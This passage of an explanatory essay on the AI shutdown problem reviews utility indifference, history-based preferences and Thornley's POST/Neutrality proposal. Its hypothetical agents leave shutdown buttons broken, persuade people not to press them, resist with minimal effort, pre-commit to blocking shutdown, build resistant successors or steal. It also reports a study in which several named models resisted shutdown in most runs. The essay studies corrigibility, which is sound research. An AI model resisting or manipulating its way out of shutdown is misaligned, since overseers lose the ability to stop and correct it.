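Earlier attempts to formalise corrigibility show the same thing. Another commenter pointed out that several of them, including *Corrigibility* itself, had already defined utility or reward over whole histories. The first formal proposal for the shutdown problem, by Stuart Armstrong, used *utility indifference*. As the reference article *utility indifference* explains, the agent has one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another for when somebody does. The designer adds a compensating amount θ to the second:

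θ = (best expected utility without a press) − (best expected utility with a press)

If the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, θ is 100, and it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But if the button breaks and fixing it would reduce the agent's utility by 1, the agent expects 99 if it repairs the button and 100 if it doesn't. It therefore leaves the button broken, so it isn't corrigible even though its utility depends on the history.

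Byrnes accepted the correction and amended the post, but maintained that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked on *Corrigibility*, seemed to expect powerful AI to care only about long-term results. Byrnes thought they hadn't properly considered an agent that cares partly about results and partly about other things.

Even a ranking of histories that looks right can reward manipulation. In the discussion, Byrnes suggested this one:

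| History | Rank |
|---|---|
| Nobody presses the off-switch | Best |
| Somebody presses it and the agent turns off | Middle |
| Somebody presses it and the agent stays on | Worst |

An agent with these preferences would shut down if somebody pressed the switch, but it would do better by persuading people not to press it. Byrnes had meant the ranking to describe a person's preferences, and suggested that the agent's own ranking could also rank manipulation lower. The commenter who raised the problem thought that deference was about what would happen if people tried to turn the agent off. If nobody presses the switch, the history may be the same whether or not the switch would have worked. Being able to stop an agent is then a modal requirement, like being able to return to the start, and a preference over single histories may not be enough.

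One objection is that deference needs only preferences about future states, because the future contains records and an agent could care about what a logbook will show about the past. Byrnes replies that the agent will alter the logbook if it can, and that if nobody can alter it, the logbook is just a way of building an agent that cares about histories. He concedes that, because the laws of physics are reversible, a ranking of histories is equivalent to some unfathomably complicated ranking of the positions of atoms at a later date. He claims only that there may be no ranking of future states that favours deference and that anyone could realistically define.

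Whether deference needs preferences about history thus depends on what the state records, as with the airline's field b. If the state leaves out who was in control along the way, an agent may need history-dependent preferences to keep deferring when it disagrees. But such preferences aren't sufficient for deference, since the agent that leaves its button broken has them too.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

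Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that doesn't need to value human control. The agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), which means it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories where shutdown comes after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories where shutdown comes after different numbers. Preference is defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

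Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and has to decide whether to resist shutdown. Resisting costs one paperclip but makes a later shutdown much more likely. In Thornley's example, the totals are:

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

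An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the two choices within each column and allows shutdown, because that is the better choice in both columns.

Thornley derives this behaviour in three steps:

1. POST extends from trajectories to gambles, given three conditions that competent agents should meet. The agent then has preferences only between gambles with the same set of possible lengths.
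2. A competent agent won't pay to make one result likelier than another if it has no preference between them. If you have no favourite among the ice creams on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.
3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown, which Thornley calls *Neutrality*. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs some time, energy or computing power, so the agent doesn't resist.

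Thornley argues that a POST agent won't choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because a competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length. Both choices then have the same possible lengths, so the agent chooses between them according to Neutrality.

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice, because one option may be better if shutdown is early and another if it is late. With some further conditions, Thornley proves a stronger result, *Neutrality+*. The agent works out an option's expected utility for each possible trajectory length, adds these up without weighting them by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest sum. This rule lets the agent invest. Suppose one option pays $1 now and nothing later, and another pays nothing now and $3 later. The first yields $1 whether shutdown is early or late, so its sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The second yields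 nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, so its sum is 0 + 3 = 3, and the agent chooses it.

Byrnes's conclusion needs adjusting given this proposal. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent can care only about how many paperclips exist at the end. It allows shutdown because it has no preference about when shutdown comes, and it needs no added preference for human control. Its choices still depend on when shutdown came, which is a fact about the history.

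No trajectory-level reward can represent these preferences, because numbers always give a complete ranking. For example, the agent has no preference between a short trajectory with one paperclip and either of two long trajectories, one with two paperclips and one with three, so all three would need the same reward. But the agent prefers three paperclips to two when both trajectories are long, so the long ones would need different rewards.

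### What can go wrong with neutrality

A neutral agent can be reckless. Suppose working honestly earns a user $1 and stealing earns $2, and the agent will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101). Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing.

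Neutrality also leaves the agent some reasons to resist. If resisting successfully would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips later, its totals for resisting become 0 and 10, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown, and Neutrality no longer rules out resistance. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since success with little effort would be even better evidence of power. In the example, this small effort raises the chance of a late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

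A neutral agent may also make commitments in advance, which Thornley calls "managing the news". Suppose it could build a robot that blocks shutdown only if a coin toss shows that earnings will be high. Late shutdowns would then be more common in profitable runs, so the expected earnings given a late shutdown would rise from $2.50 to about $3.33. Thornley replies that such commitments use up resources, and that an agent that can't bind itself in advance won't resist shutdown once it has seen how the coin landed.

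The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, that training different agents would be difficult, and that people would notice it more easily.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent in a small grid world can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and lets it collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins. Its loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Thornley expects real agents to be uncertain about the length of a run rather than able to choose it, but the stealing example shows that ignoring the chance of shutdown can lead to large losses there too.

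Neutrality isn't enough for full corrigibility either. Repairing a broken shutdown button takes effort and makes early shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent leaves the button broken unless its other preferences favour the repair. Thornley aims only to create agents that people can shut down.

### The training reward and the preferences it produces

An agent's preferences are the ranking that governs its choices after training, and they can differ from the training reward. The method for training POST agents relies on this difference. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, penalise an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In a simplified version, a run gets a reward of 1 if its length differs from the previous run's and 0.5 otherwise. The agent can't remember the previous length, so it can't deliberately alternate. Always choosing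 the same length earns 0.5 per run, while choosing between two lengths at random earns 0.75 on average.

The reward favours variety across runs, but the trained agent should have no preference between lengths within a run. What a run earns depends on other runs, so this isn't a trajectory-level reward in the usual sense. Thorstad reports that agents trained this way in grid worlds scored close to the maximum, both for choosing lengths at random and for collecting coins within each length.

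Training can also produce preferences that nobody intended. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that has learned to do well in training and then meets a new situation, where it can either shut down or enter a state that it can keep returning to. Suppose its learned reward function gives 5 for shutting down and 1 for each visit to the other state, and that repeated visits are worth three times a single visit after discounting. The agent then prefers shutdown, by 5 to 3. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the other state 15, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both reward functions fit the training equally well, because neither state occurred in it. The more states the agent can reach and keep returning to, the more of these swaps there are, and the smaller the share of fitting reward functions that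 favour shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this makes avoiding shutdown likely only if training is equally likely to produce every reward function that fits the training data. Real models generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Likewise, what a model learns from requests to stop may carry over to new requests.

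Experiments haven't settled how well it carries over. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated resistance in three leading models. In most of these models, resistance may have come from unclear instructions rather than a lasting preference for staying on.

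As with the two email agents, a penalty for resisting shutdown might produce an agent that defers or one that merely avoids the penalty.
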